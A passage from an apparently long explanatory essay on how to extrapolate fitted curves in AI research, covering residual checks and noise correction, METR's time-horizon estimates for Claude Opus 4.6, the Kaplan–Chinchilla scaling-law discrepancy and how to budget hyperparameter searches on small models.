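|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.80 | 3.75 | +1.4% |
| 10 | 3.22 | 3.26 | −1.4% |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.84 | −1.4% |
| 1,000 | 2.51 | 2.47 | +1.4% |
| 1,000,000 (not measured) | 2.05 | 1.63 | +26% |

The forecast is impossible, even though the curve fits every point to within 1.5%. The forecast is below the floor of 1.8, which no model can reach, and the fitted curve has already crossed that floor at a C of about 200,000.

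The developer can detect the problem from the signs of the residuals, which are positive at both ends and negative in the middle. On logarithmic axes the true curve gradually flattens, so a straight line fitted to it runs too low at both ends and too high in between. Beyond C = 1,000 the true curve keeps flattening and the line doesn't, so the gap grows. The size of the residuals doesn't show this pattern, so the developer should plot them in order of C as well as check that they are small.

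With only four points, this pattern of signs would turn up about one time in five even if the true relation were a straight line and the measurements contained only random errors. The pattern is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the relation is curved. With twenty points, a long run of positive residuals at each end and a long run of negative ones between them would be much harder to attribute to chance.

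### Tools for finding the bend

If the developer trains several models at each size, a *lack-of-fit test* can separate a bend from luck. It compares how far the averages lie from the line with how much the repeated runs differ from each other:

F = [r Σd² / (m − p)] / s².

Here r is the number of runs at each size, d the distance of each average from the line, m the number of sizes, p the number of fitted parameters and s the standard deviation of repeated runs. Suppose each of the four sizes has three runs whose average equals the true value, and repeated runs differ by 0.5%. With d and s in per cent, Σd² is about 8, so F = (3 × 8 / 2) / 0.25 = 48. Values above about 4.5 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the line clearly does not fit.

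If repeated runs differ by 2% instead, F is only 3 and the line passes, but the forecast is just as wrong as before. A pass means the data are consistent with a straight line, and noisy data are consistent with many other curves too.

Leaving out each end measurement in turn and refitting the power law requires no repeated runs. The predicted loss at the target is 1.52 without the measurement at C = 1,000 and 1.72 without the one at C = 1. If the power law were correct and the data free of error, the two predictions would match. The forecast rises as the data move closer to the target, which suggests that 1.63 is too low. Even a line through only the last two points gives 1.80, so the check can detect the bend but not correct for it.

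Adding a floor to the formula corrects most of the bias. Solving for the floor from the top three measurements gives exactly 1.8, because the invented data are perfect. If the measurement at C = 1,000 is 0.5% too low, the estimated floor drops to 1.64 and the forecast is 1.98. If it is 0.5% too high, the floor is 1.93 and the forecast is 2.12. This small error changes the floor a lot, but both forecasts are still within 4% of the truth. The pure power law is 20% too low even with perfect data, so the developer gains far more here from choosing the right formula than from measuring precisely. The reason to include a floor comes from knowledge about text, as Norton's account would suggest.

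When nobody knows the right formula, a *spline* can help find a bend in the data. A spline is a flexible curve made of short polynomial pieces that join smoothly at points called knots. Fitting one takes many more than four data points. Splines are bad for extending the curve past the last data point, because their path there depends on how the analyst defined them.

*Cross-validation* tests whether the extra flexibility improves prediction. The analyst leaves out part of the data, fits the curve to the rest and measures how well it predicts the missing part. If the data come in groups, such as ten versions of one puzzle, the analyst has to leave out a whole group at a time. Otherwise the curve can do well on one version because it was fitted to the other nine. This kind of cross-validation only compares curves inside the measured range, and the curve that predicts better there may predict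 worse outside it, as with the sine and the cubic.

### Errors in the horizontal variable

Those checks assume that the points' horizontal positions are correct. That is reasonable for training compute, which developers can count, but less so for a quantity such as the time a task takes a person, because people work at different speeds and sometimes nobody has timed the task.

Random errors in the horizontal variable flatten a fitted line. They spread the points out sideways while leaving their heights alone, so the same rise stretches over a longer distance. For a straight line and errors unrelated to the true values,

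fitted slope = true slope × V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of the true values and E the variance of the errors. Suppose task lengths, counted in doublings, have a standard deviation of 2 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. Then the factor is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, and the fitted slope is 20% too shallow.

The same factor explains why the longest labels tend to be too long and the shortest too short. A task can reach the top of the list by being long or by having a label that is too high, and the tasks at the top usually have some of both. Suppose the typical task takes one hour and another is labelled 16 hours, four doublings more. If lengths and errors both follow bell curves on the doubling scale, the best guess for that task is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 doublings above one hour, or about 9 hours.

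Analysts can't remove the errors from the labels, but they can use *SIMEX*, short for simulation and extrapolation, to estimate the result without them. They add random errors to the labels, refit the curve, repeat this with larger errors and plot how the result changes. They then extend that trend back to where the errors would be zero.

If the true slope in the example above is 1, the original data give an estimate of 0.80. Doubling the variance of the errors gives 0.67, and tripling it gives 0.57. Extrapolating to zero error gives 0.93 with a straight line through the first two values, 0.96 with an exponential through the same two, and 0.97 with a quadratic through all three. All three results are closer to the true slope than 0.80 is, though none equals it. SIMEX is itself an extrapolation, from data with extra errors to data with none, so its answer depends on which curve the analyst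 chooses. It also requires knowing how large the original errors are.

### How METR measures time horizons

All of these problems arise in one of the best-known measurements of AI progress, the *time horizon* reported by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean the AI works for 12 hours. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

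The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR pays professionals to attempt most of them and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no usable times, someone estimates the length. Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the suite that METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, which range in length from about a second to more than 20 hours.

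Each AI attempts each task several times. METR then fits a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, h the 50% horizon and β the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, p is one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

t₈₀ = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, so β is about 0.6. Both horizons are calculated from the same two fitted numbers. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa, a lead author on METR's original paper, points out that better results on long tasks can therefore lower the 80% horizon by flattening the curve.

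### How easy tasks raised the horizon

In March 2026, Alexander Barry wrote an analysis for METR of how much the horizons depend on analytical choices. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time and so was closest to the end of the task suite.

The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. The fitting method heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose a curve gives an AI a 99.9% chance of success on tasks that it completes 90% of the time. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, that curve scores about as badly on those tasks as one that gives every task a 50% chance. Minimising this penalty flattens the whole curve, including the part that covers tasks that take hours.

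A flatter curve raises the 50% horizon of a strong system and lowers that of a weak one. A hypothetical AI that completes 75% of two-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of 6 hours with β = 1 and 12.5 hours with β = 0.6. For a weak AI that completes only 25% of two-hour tasks, the same change lowers the horizon from 40 minutes to 19. Flattening therefore exaggerates the difference between their horizons.

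Barry tested this by counting all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. The change had a large effect only on Opus 4.6, because the other models had enough difficult tasks to constrain the curve.

METR had accidentally made the flattening worse. Its software included *regularization*, which here meant a penalty on steep curves. Analysts often use regularization to keep fitted numbers from becoming extreme, but in this case it made every curve slightly too shallow, which tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. METR fixed the mistake on 3 March 2026, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

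### What happened at the long end

The estimate for Opus 4.6 also depends heavily on a few tasks. About 15% of the suite is public, so a developer could in principle have trained a model on those tasks. Without them, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of long machine-learning tasks. Opus 4.6 always completed one that its predecessor, Opus 4.5, never had, and did much better on three others. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised these. Barry thinks the results are probably genuine, since Opus 4.6 is generally good at this type of task. If so, the difference between 12 hours and 7 mostly reflects how few tasks there are at that length, and neither figure is the correct one.

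The labels on the long tasks are also noisy. METR (2026) reports that Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only five of which had measured human times. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of estimated lengths fall within a factor of four. A model that completes a task labelled 16 hours may have done work that takes a human nine.

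Barry used SIMEX to estimate the effect. He generated 200 datasets at each level of added noise and assumed that the horizon changes exponentially with the amount of noise. Extending the trend back to zero noise reduced Opus 4.6's estimated horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. When he added about as much noise as he thought the labels already contained, the increase in the horizon ranged from zero to 150% across individual datasets. He couldn't rule out either no correction or a 60% reduction.

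| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard curve, after the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| All tasks, corrected for noise with SIMEX | 7 h 38 min |
| The same, with one steepness shared by all AI models | 7 h 51 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

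A simpler check was to cap every label at eight hours. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by only 10 to 15%, so a few implausibly long labels can't be the reason those horizons are so high.

Barry also tried about ten other curves, including splines and a logistic curve with a maximum of 99.5% instead of 100%, so that an occasional failure on an easy task would distort the fit less. Among reasonable methods, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. He compared the methods by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every AI did best, apparently because estimating a separate steepness for each one added more noise than information.

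These corrections mostly lower the 50% horizon, but others would raise it. METR's task lengths leave out people who tried and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. Treating the lowest figure in the table as the careful estimate would therefore be a mistake.

### When a model completes nearly everything

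To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

METR's 95% interval for the model is wide, running from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. The top is more than five times the central estimate, and the bottom is less than half of it. Every figure in the table lies inside the interval, although the lowest only just does. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying that they "really mean it" when they call the measurement "extremely noisy".

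Adding long tasks narrows the interval. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its central estimate to 2.3 times. The interval was wide again for the next model, Opus 4.6. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing task suite.

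In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that the suite lacks hard enough tasks only for measuring 50% horizons, and still has plenty for 80% or 95%. The suite does have plenty of harder tasks above the 80% horizon of a model such as Opus 4.6. But METR estimates that horizon from a curve that also has to fit the long tasks and the failures on very short ones, so having those harder tasks doesn't make the estimate reliable. Kwa would prefer a spline, but the suite has too few tasks to support many more parameters. He estimates that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length to measure a 99% horizon. Even then, if 2% of them were broken, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

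Repeating attempts at the same tasks can't replace adding more tasks. METR reports that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Eight attempts at a task that a model always completes give little more information than one attempt.

### A flat stretch in the middle

The logistic curve also assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's 228 tasks and results from 26 AIs. They replaced the logarithm of time with a spline that could rise quickly in some places and slowly in others. All the AIs shared the same spline, so it describes how task length relates to difficulty for AIs generally.

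The spline was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AIs than shorter ones. An AI whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of tasks into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They compared two versions of their method with the shared-steepness curve that had done best in Barry's tests. Both versions had better average scores than that curve on all twelve measures of accuracy. The improvement came largely from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual AIs it was too small to distinguish from chance. Barry had also tried splines, but they didn't beat the logistic curve, probably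 because he fitted a separate spline to each AI.

For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so this work doesn't settle how long Opus 4.6's horizon is. But it shows that a pattern in the residuals can go unnoticed in the middle of the range when one formula is fitted to tasks lasting from a second to a day. For several models from the GPT-4 period, the new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals, which account for the choice of tasks but not for the possibility that the curve is wrong.

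Their method also gives each AI an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do. METR's plot may therefore be a good record of how able the models are, while the hours it assigns to each one are less certain.

They warn that the relation between task length and difficulty may not stay linear beyond the present tasks. Difficulty might barely increase between one day and one week, or it might rise sharply, and checks that assume a straight line won't detect either. This became a practical concern almost immediately, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take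 humans far longer than before, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks can extend the range the suite measures, but METR has to work out again how their length relates to their difficulty.

### Other criticisms, and what survives them

Some critics think better curves would not solve the main problem. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are too artificial, and the sample of people who attempted them too small and biased, to support conclusions about automating work. METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than real jobs, which involve other people and goals that no program can score. Kwa adds that horizons for visual computer work were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. These are system gaps and outcome gaps, as defined earlier, and changing how we treat the ends of the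 curve will not close them.

The curve's shape also can't establish that an AI's risk of failing declines as it works through a task, although several analysts concluded this from it. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a mixture of tasks can produce the same shape even if the risk on each task is constant. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, and an AI has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of work on them without failing. The other half are hard, and its chance is 10% per hour. Its average success rate is 50% on one-hour tasks and 41% on two-hour tasks, whereas a constant 50% chance per hour would give 25% on two-hour tasks. The risk seems to fall only because most of the successes on longer tasks are on easy ones.

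*How to game the METR plot*, published in December 2025 by the pseudonymous shash42, challenges METR's numbers more directly. The best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of that length. The topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes even though it completed about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours. It failed all of the roughly six tasks between two and four hours, which pulled the whole curve down, so the bias at the end of the range made the model look worse.

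shash42 also suspected that the logistic curve almost guarantees an exponential trend in horizons. A METR employee replied by fitting a crude straight line to each model's success rates, and the trend was still exponential. Another commenter used only the tasks close to each length, with no overall formula, and got wider intervals but a similar trend. shash42 accepted that the choice of curve probably doesn't matter for the trend, but still worried that developers train their models on the same topics that METR tests.

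The noise correction has little effect on the trend because horizons have grown so much. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes in 2023. Going from there to 12 hours takes 7.5 doublings, and going to the corrected 7 hours 38 minutes takes 6.8. The correction therefore removes more than a third of the horizon but less than a tenth of the doublings. ErnestScribbler likewise found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while an error in human times as large as the usual difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

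That protection is much weaker over short periods. Opus 4.6's horizon was about twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which was only two months older. Lee points out that nobody could tell from those figures whether progress had sped up or the measurement had become noisier.

Errors that depend on a task's length distort the trend more than errors that affect all tasks equally. If every label were twice the true length, every horizon would double and the trend would keep its slope. If only the long labels were too high, recent models would look too good and progress would look too fast. Kwa reports a colleague's concern that this could distort estimates of how much progress accelerated in 2025, since most of the longer tasks have no measured times. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people. The times for hard tasks would then be too short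 compared with those for easy tasks, and progress would look too slow. Testing for this requires data on who attempted which task, which ErnestScribbler has asked METR to release.

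## Avoiding errors in the small-scale measurements

Scaling laws have the same weakness as METR's trend, because an error that is largest in the smallest models tilts the fitted line.

Take again the developer who measures the loss at C = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and extends a straight line to C = 1,000,000. Suppose the true relation really is a straight line on logarithmic axes, but poor tuning has raised the four losses by 4%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%. With the weights worked out earlier, the forecast changes by

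(−1.1 × 4%) + (−0.2 × 2%) + (0.7 × 1%) + (1.6 × 0.5%) = −3.3%.

Although every measurement is too high, the forecast is too low, so careless work on the smallest models makes the largest one look better than it will be. Each further factor of ten in C lowers the forecast by another 1.15%, leaving it nearly 7% too low at C = 1,000,000,000.

Errors of this kind helped persuade developers to train models of the wrong size for about two years.

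### How big a model to train

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Training takes roughly C = 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so doubling one means halving the other. The usual formula for the loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited model, and the third is the extra loss from having limited text. To find the best split, replace D with C/(6N) and look for the N that gives the lowest loss. It grows in proportion to C^a, where

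a = β / (α + β),

and the best amount of text grows as C^(1−a). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5 and the two should grow at the same rate.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated *a*, the exponent relating optimal model size to training compute, at 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated it at about 0.5. A developer with 100 times more compute would train a model 29 times as large on 3.5 times as much text if they used Kaplan's exponent, but would increase both tenfold if they used Hoffmann's.

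To test their answer, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on four times as much text, and it did better on a wide range of benchmarks. By then Kaplan's law had influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, which therefore had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on.

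### Why the two groups disagreed

Chinchilla showed that its advice was better than Kaplan's, but not what had gone wrong in Kaplan's work. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) identified the causes in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by reproducing Kaplan's result and then correcting one thing at a time. They analysed over 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table gives their results on one of two datasets, and the results on the other were similar.

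| Set-up | Exponent a | Best number of tokens per parameter, over the budgets tested |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up, reproduced | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warm-up also shortened | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Settings tuned for each size, without decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

Kaplan's own figure before a correction for batch size was 0.88, which is the one the top row reproduces.

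When Kaplan's group counted parameters and compute, they left out the model's last layer, which scores every token that could come next. This understated compute by roughly 10% in the larger models and 90% in the smallest. Suppose the best model size really grows from 10 million to 100 million parameters while the training text also grows tenfold. Compute then grows 100-fold, so a, the exponent relating model size to compute, is 0.5. If the count misses 90% of the small model and 10% of the large one, the model appears to grow from 1 million to 90 million parameters and compute appears to grow 900-fold. That raises a to log 90 / log 900, or 0.66, so the miscount alone could account for most of the error in the group's estimate.

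The *warm-up* is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from a low value. Kaplan's group gave every model the same warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens. For small models this was about as long as the best training run, or longer, so they needed extra text to get past it. Once the compute budget was large enough to train beyond the warm-up, the best amount of text grew slowly, and it looked as if extra compute should go into a bigger model. Porian and colleagues instead used one warm-up token per parameter.

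The remaining error came from *hyperparameters*, the settings a developer chooses before training. One is the batch size, the amount of text in each training step. With a batch of about half a million tokens, the smallest models trained for only a few hundred steps at their best budgets. Porian's group chose the batch size, the learning rate and one of the Adam optimizer's averaging settings separately for each model size.

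Hoffmann and colleagues had instead suspected that Kaplan's group failed to match the *decay*, the gradual lowering of the learning rate, to the length of each run. Correcting this moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the exponent in the bottom row of the table is 0.50 with no decay. Decay lowers the loss, and by more in larger runs, but it has little effect on the best split.

The quality of the fit would not have revealed the errors. R², the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for, was 0.999 in the top row and 0.997 in the bottom one. An error that changes smoothly with scale can leave the points on an almost straight line, without the residual patterns described earlier. Plotting the loss against compute would not have revealed the errors either. Porian and colleagues found that the curves from the first and last set-ups almost coincide, because the first set-up's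 losses were too high and its compute was too low, and the two errors cancelled.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They used the formula fitted to Hoffmann's data to work out what Kaplan's group would have found with smaller models and without counting the *embedding*, the table that turns each token into numbers. This gave an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the fitted constants they used. They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embedding.

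This explains Kaplan's 0.73 without any mention of warm-up. Porian's group replies that the uncorrected 0.88 still needs explaining, and that the long warm-up is part of the reason. However much each error contributed, they all shrink as models grow. The uncounted layers become negligible, a fixed warm-up becomes a small part of training, and tuning matters less. A group with enough compute could therefore have made all of these mistakes and still got roughly the right exponent.

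### A mistake in fitting the curve

Hoffmann's group also made a mistake, though not in the measurements. They estimated the best split in three ways. The third, fitting the formula for L directly, disagreed with the other two. It implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but they had trained Chinchilla on 20.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, excluded five outliers and fitted the formula again. The exponent β rose from 0.285 to 0.366, the irreducible loss from 1.69 to 1.82 and *a* from 0.454 to 0.513. Under the new fit, the optimal ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods.

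The fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that they met the program's condition for having found the best fit. One of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed this. The published paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because β is the exponent of a very large number, this small change raises the third term of the formula by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

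The reported confidence interval for a, 0.454 to 0.455, could have alerted a careful reader to an error. Besiroglu and colleagues got an 80% interval about 50 times as wide. Intervals narrow with the square root of the number of runs, so they estimate that Hoffmann's group would have needed about 600,000 runs to get an interval as narrow as the one it published. The group probably had fewer than 500.

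*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original analysis against various changes and concluded that its practical guidance is robust. The formula is less settled. *Skaling* (2026) uses a formula that combines Hoffmann's exponents with the way Kaplan's formula links model size and text. When fitted to one full grid of runs, the old and new formulas had similar errors at the furthest test points. When the fit used only an L-shaped selection of those runs, the old formula's error was about six times as large.

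### The case against small models

These episodes gave reason to doubt any law fitted to small models. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that most did not give enough detail to repeat the work. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, and 19 shared their analysis code. Most used no model above a billion parameters, and most did not report any meaningful check of the fitted law.

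Li and colleagues then fitted laws to three sets of runs, including their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters, and changed one choice at a time. When they used only models of up to about 100 million parameters, the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters shifted a great deal. It also depended on the range of ratios in the data. When they fitted only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the recommended ratio for large budgets was below 18, and when they fitted only runs with at least 22, it was above 22.

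The learning rate had a similar effect. The best rate for their smallest models was four times that for their largest, so using one rate throughout put some sizes at a disadvantage. The fitted law changed a lot depending on the rate they picked. They recommend that every paper report its formula, how the models were trained and tuned, which measurements were kept and how the curve was fitted.

### Hundreds of settings per size

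In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) think small-scale measurements go wrong because almost nobody tunes small models enough. They fitted a law to models with 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, used models of 67 and 134 million to make decisions during the research, and kept models of 268 million for the final test. At each of the four smallest sizes, they tried more than 800 random combinations of seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate, batch size and length of warm-up.

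They then refitted the law as if they had tried fewer combinations at each size. With 4 combinations, no law was visible. With 16, they still couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it became accurate. With the full search, the law predicted the losses of the 268-million-parameter models to within about 0.0045 bits per character (loss measured per character instead of per token).

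Other choices mattered less to whether a law appeared, but they still made the error on the final test much smaller. Choosing the best settings separately for each length of training halved the squared error, and decaying the learning rate cut it by 98%. Lourie and colleagues call these choices refinements because the law was recognisable without them.

Lourie's group also tried six ways of counting parameters, and all six gave a reasonable law. This is consistent with the 2024 papers, because Lourie's group judged how well each law predicted the loss, while Porian's and Pearce's groups studied how to split the compute. The two coinciding curves in Porian's experiments show that a law can fit the loss well and still be badly wrong about the split.

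Small models need so much searching because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random combinations therefore have a 72% chance of all missing that range with the smaller model, and a 27% chance with the larger one. The small model's loss will usually be too high and the large model's about right, which is the tilt described at the start of this section. Getting within 0.1 bits isn't enough either, because that is more than 20 times the error of the final law.

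The number of hyperparameters that make a real difference also falls with size, eventually to one. Call this number γ. Near the best combination, the loss rises like the sides of a bowl, and the share of combinations within a small gap ε of the best loss is proportional to ε^(γ/2). The best of M random tries typically lands where that share is about 1/M, so the gap shrinks as M^(−2/γ). In an example from the paper, 100 tries with γ = 2 get as close to the best loss as 14 tries with γ = 1 or 858 with γ = 3. (The example ignores random differences between repeated runs.)

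### A test on an old question

Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on a question that took researchers nearly three years to settle: where a transformer, the usual design for a language model, should apply its *normalization layers*. These layers keep the numbers passing through the network in a steady range. The original design applied them after each block's output had been added to its input (*post-norm*). Later designs apply them at the start of the block (*pre-norm*), which is now standard.

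The experiment covered 511 combinations for post-norm models at 4 million parameters, 512 at 34 million and 128 at 134 million, and 128 combinations at each size for pre-norm models. Training compute rises with the square of model size if the amount of text grows in proportion, so the whole experiment used about as much compute as five training runs of a billion-parameter model. The analysis then went through four diagnostics.

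1. Have we tuned thoroughly? Near the best loss, the scores from a random search should follow the pattern that the bowl implies. The pre-norm scores did so readily. The post-norm scores did so only very close to the best, so good settings were harder to find.
2. Will scaling up be easy? Good settings should become more common as models grow. For pre-norm they clearly did. For post-norm the improvement was slight, and many combinations remained stuck at a worse loss.
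3. Does the loss still track ability? On several benchmarks, models of both designs with equal loss had similar scores.
4. Do the scaling laws appear? They fitted each law at the two smaller sizes and checked it at 134 million. The pre-norm law predicted very well and the post-norm law only reasonably.

Pre-norm had the better scaling law over the sizes tested. At larger sizes, post-norm was predicted to eventually overtake pre-norm if each design was assumed to have its own irreducible loss, but not if both were assumed to have the same one. Lourie's group chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better at the sizes they tested.

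That seems right, and there is another reason to distrust the forecast that post-norm wins. If post-norm was still under-tuned, its losses were probably too high mainly at the small sizes, which would make its curve too steep and its predicted loss at large sizes too low. But everyone involved already knew that pre-norm was the accepted answer, so the method would be more convincing if it settled an open question.

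### How far to trust a well-tuned law

The ambiguity about post-norm is an example of a general limit that Lourie and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted several laws, each to a separate sample of 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes. The laws agreed near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied wildly. Far from the data, the other two terms of the formula shrink, so the irreducible loss makes up most of the predicted loss. A comparison of two designs there therefore depends mainly on two poor estimates of the irreducible loss.

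This partly reconciles their optimism with the survey. Going from 34 million to 268 million parameters multiplies size by 8 and compute by about 64. In Li's experiments, the recommendations that depended on the range of the data were for budgets above 10²² operations, about 700 times the compute of Lourie's largest runs. Li's group also studied the best split, which Lourie's final test did not check.

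Tuning may explain part of the rest. Li and colleagues describe a search over learning rates, which is much narrower than a search over seven hyperparameters. But Lourie's group did not repeat Li's comparisons with thoroughly tuned models, so nobody knows how many of the shifts would disappear. For now, a law fitted to thoroughly tuned small models can be trusted to predict the loss of a model several times larger, but can't be trusted much to predict the best split at a budget thousands of times larger. Lourie's group also limits its method to changes in the model, because a change in the training text can break the link between loss and ability.

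### Dividing a fixed budget

Few developers can do 800 runs at every size, so they have to decide where a search would help most. Lourie and colleagues give a procedure for this in an appendix.

1. Choose K model sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and the amount of text for each. Work out the cost c of one run at each size, using 6ND.
2. Calculate how strongly the measurement at each size affects the forecast. With u for the logarithm of scale, ū for its average over the K sizes and u* for the target, the weight of size j is h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū) / Σ(u_k − ū)².
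3. Estimate γ for each size. Lourie's group suggests 2 for the smaller models and 1 for the larger ones.
4. Set the number of runs at each size to M_j = [2|h_j|A_j / (γ_j λ c_j)]^(γ_j/(γ_j + 2)). Here A_j reflects how widely losses vary between settings at that size. The number λ is the same for all sizes, and the developer adjusts it until the total cost equals the budget.
5. After the search, check that the gap to the best loss shrank with the number of runs as γ implies.

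The formula in the fourth step minimises the sum of the tuning errors, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. The paper's example has four sizes, each run uses four times as much compute as one at the size below, and the target is one step beyond the largest. The table adds an invented compute budget equal to 1,000 of the smallest runs, and assumes that losses have the same spread at every size.

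| Cost of one run | Weight in the forecast | γ | Number of runs | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 2 | 98 | 10% |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | under 1% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 1 | 13 | 21% |
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 68% |

Most of the runs go to the smallest models, although the largest models use most of the compute. Dividing the same compute budget so that every size gets the same number of runs would allow about 12 runs per size. This would more than double the weighted error, almost entirely because the smallest models would be poorly tuned.

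Lourie's group has not yet tried this procedure on real models, and giving the second size only one run looks risky. It gets one run because its weight is zero, but the weight is zero only if the fit is a straight line on logarithmic axes and the target is one step away. If the formula includes an irreducible loss, the middle sizes help to determine it. A bend would also show at those sizes, and a single untuned run isn't enough to tell a bend from bad settings. It would be safer to give up one or two of the largest runs, each of which uses as much compute as 16 runs at the second size, and run the second size more times.

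## Working out how uncertain the prediction is

Even a thoroughly tuned set of small models gives a forecast with some error. The forecaster has to estimate that error to know whether it is within the tolerated limit.

The prediction is uncertain partly because the measurements are noisy, since two training runs with the same settings end with slightly different losses. This noise also makes the parameters of the fitted curve, such as its slope, uncertain. The curve may also have the wrong shape, and uncertainty about the shape is called *model-form uncertainty*. The standard formulas account for uncertainty from noise and parameters but not from the curve's shape, although a wrong shape is often the largest source of error when the target is far from the measured range.

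### Extending a straight line
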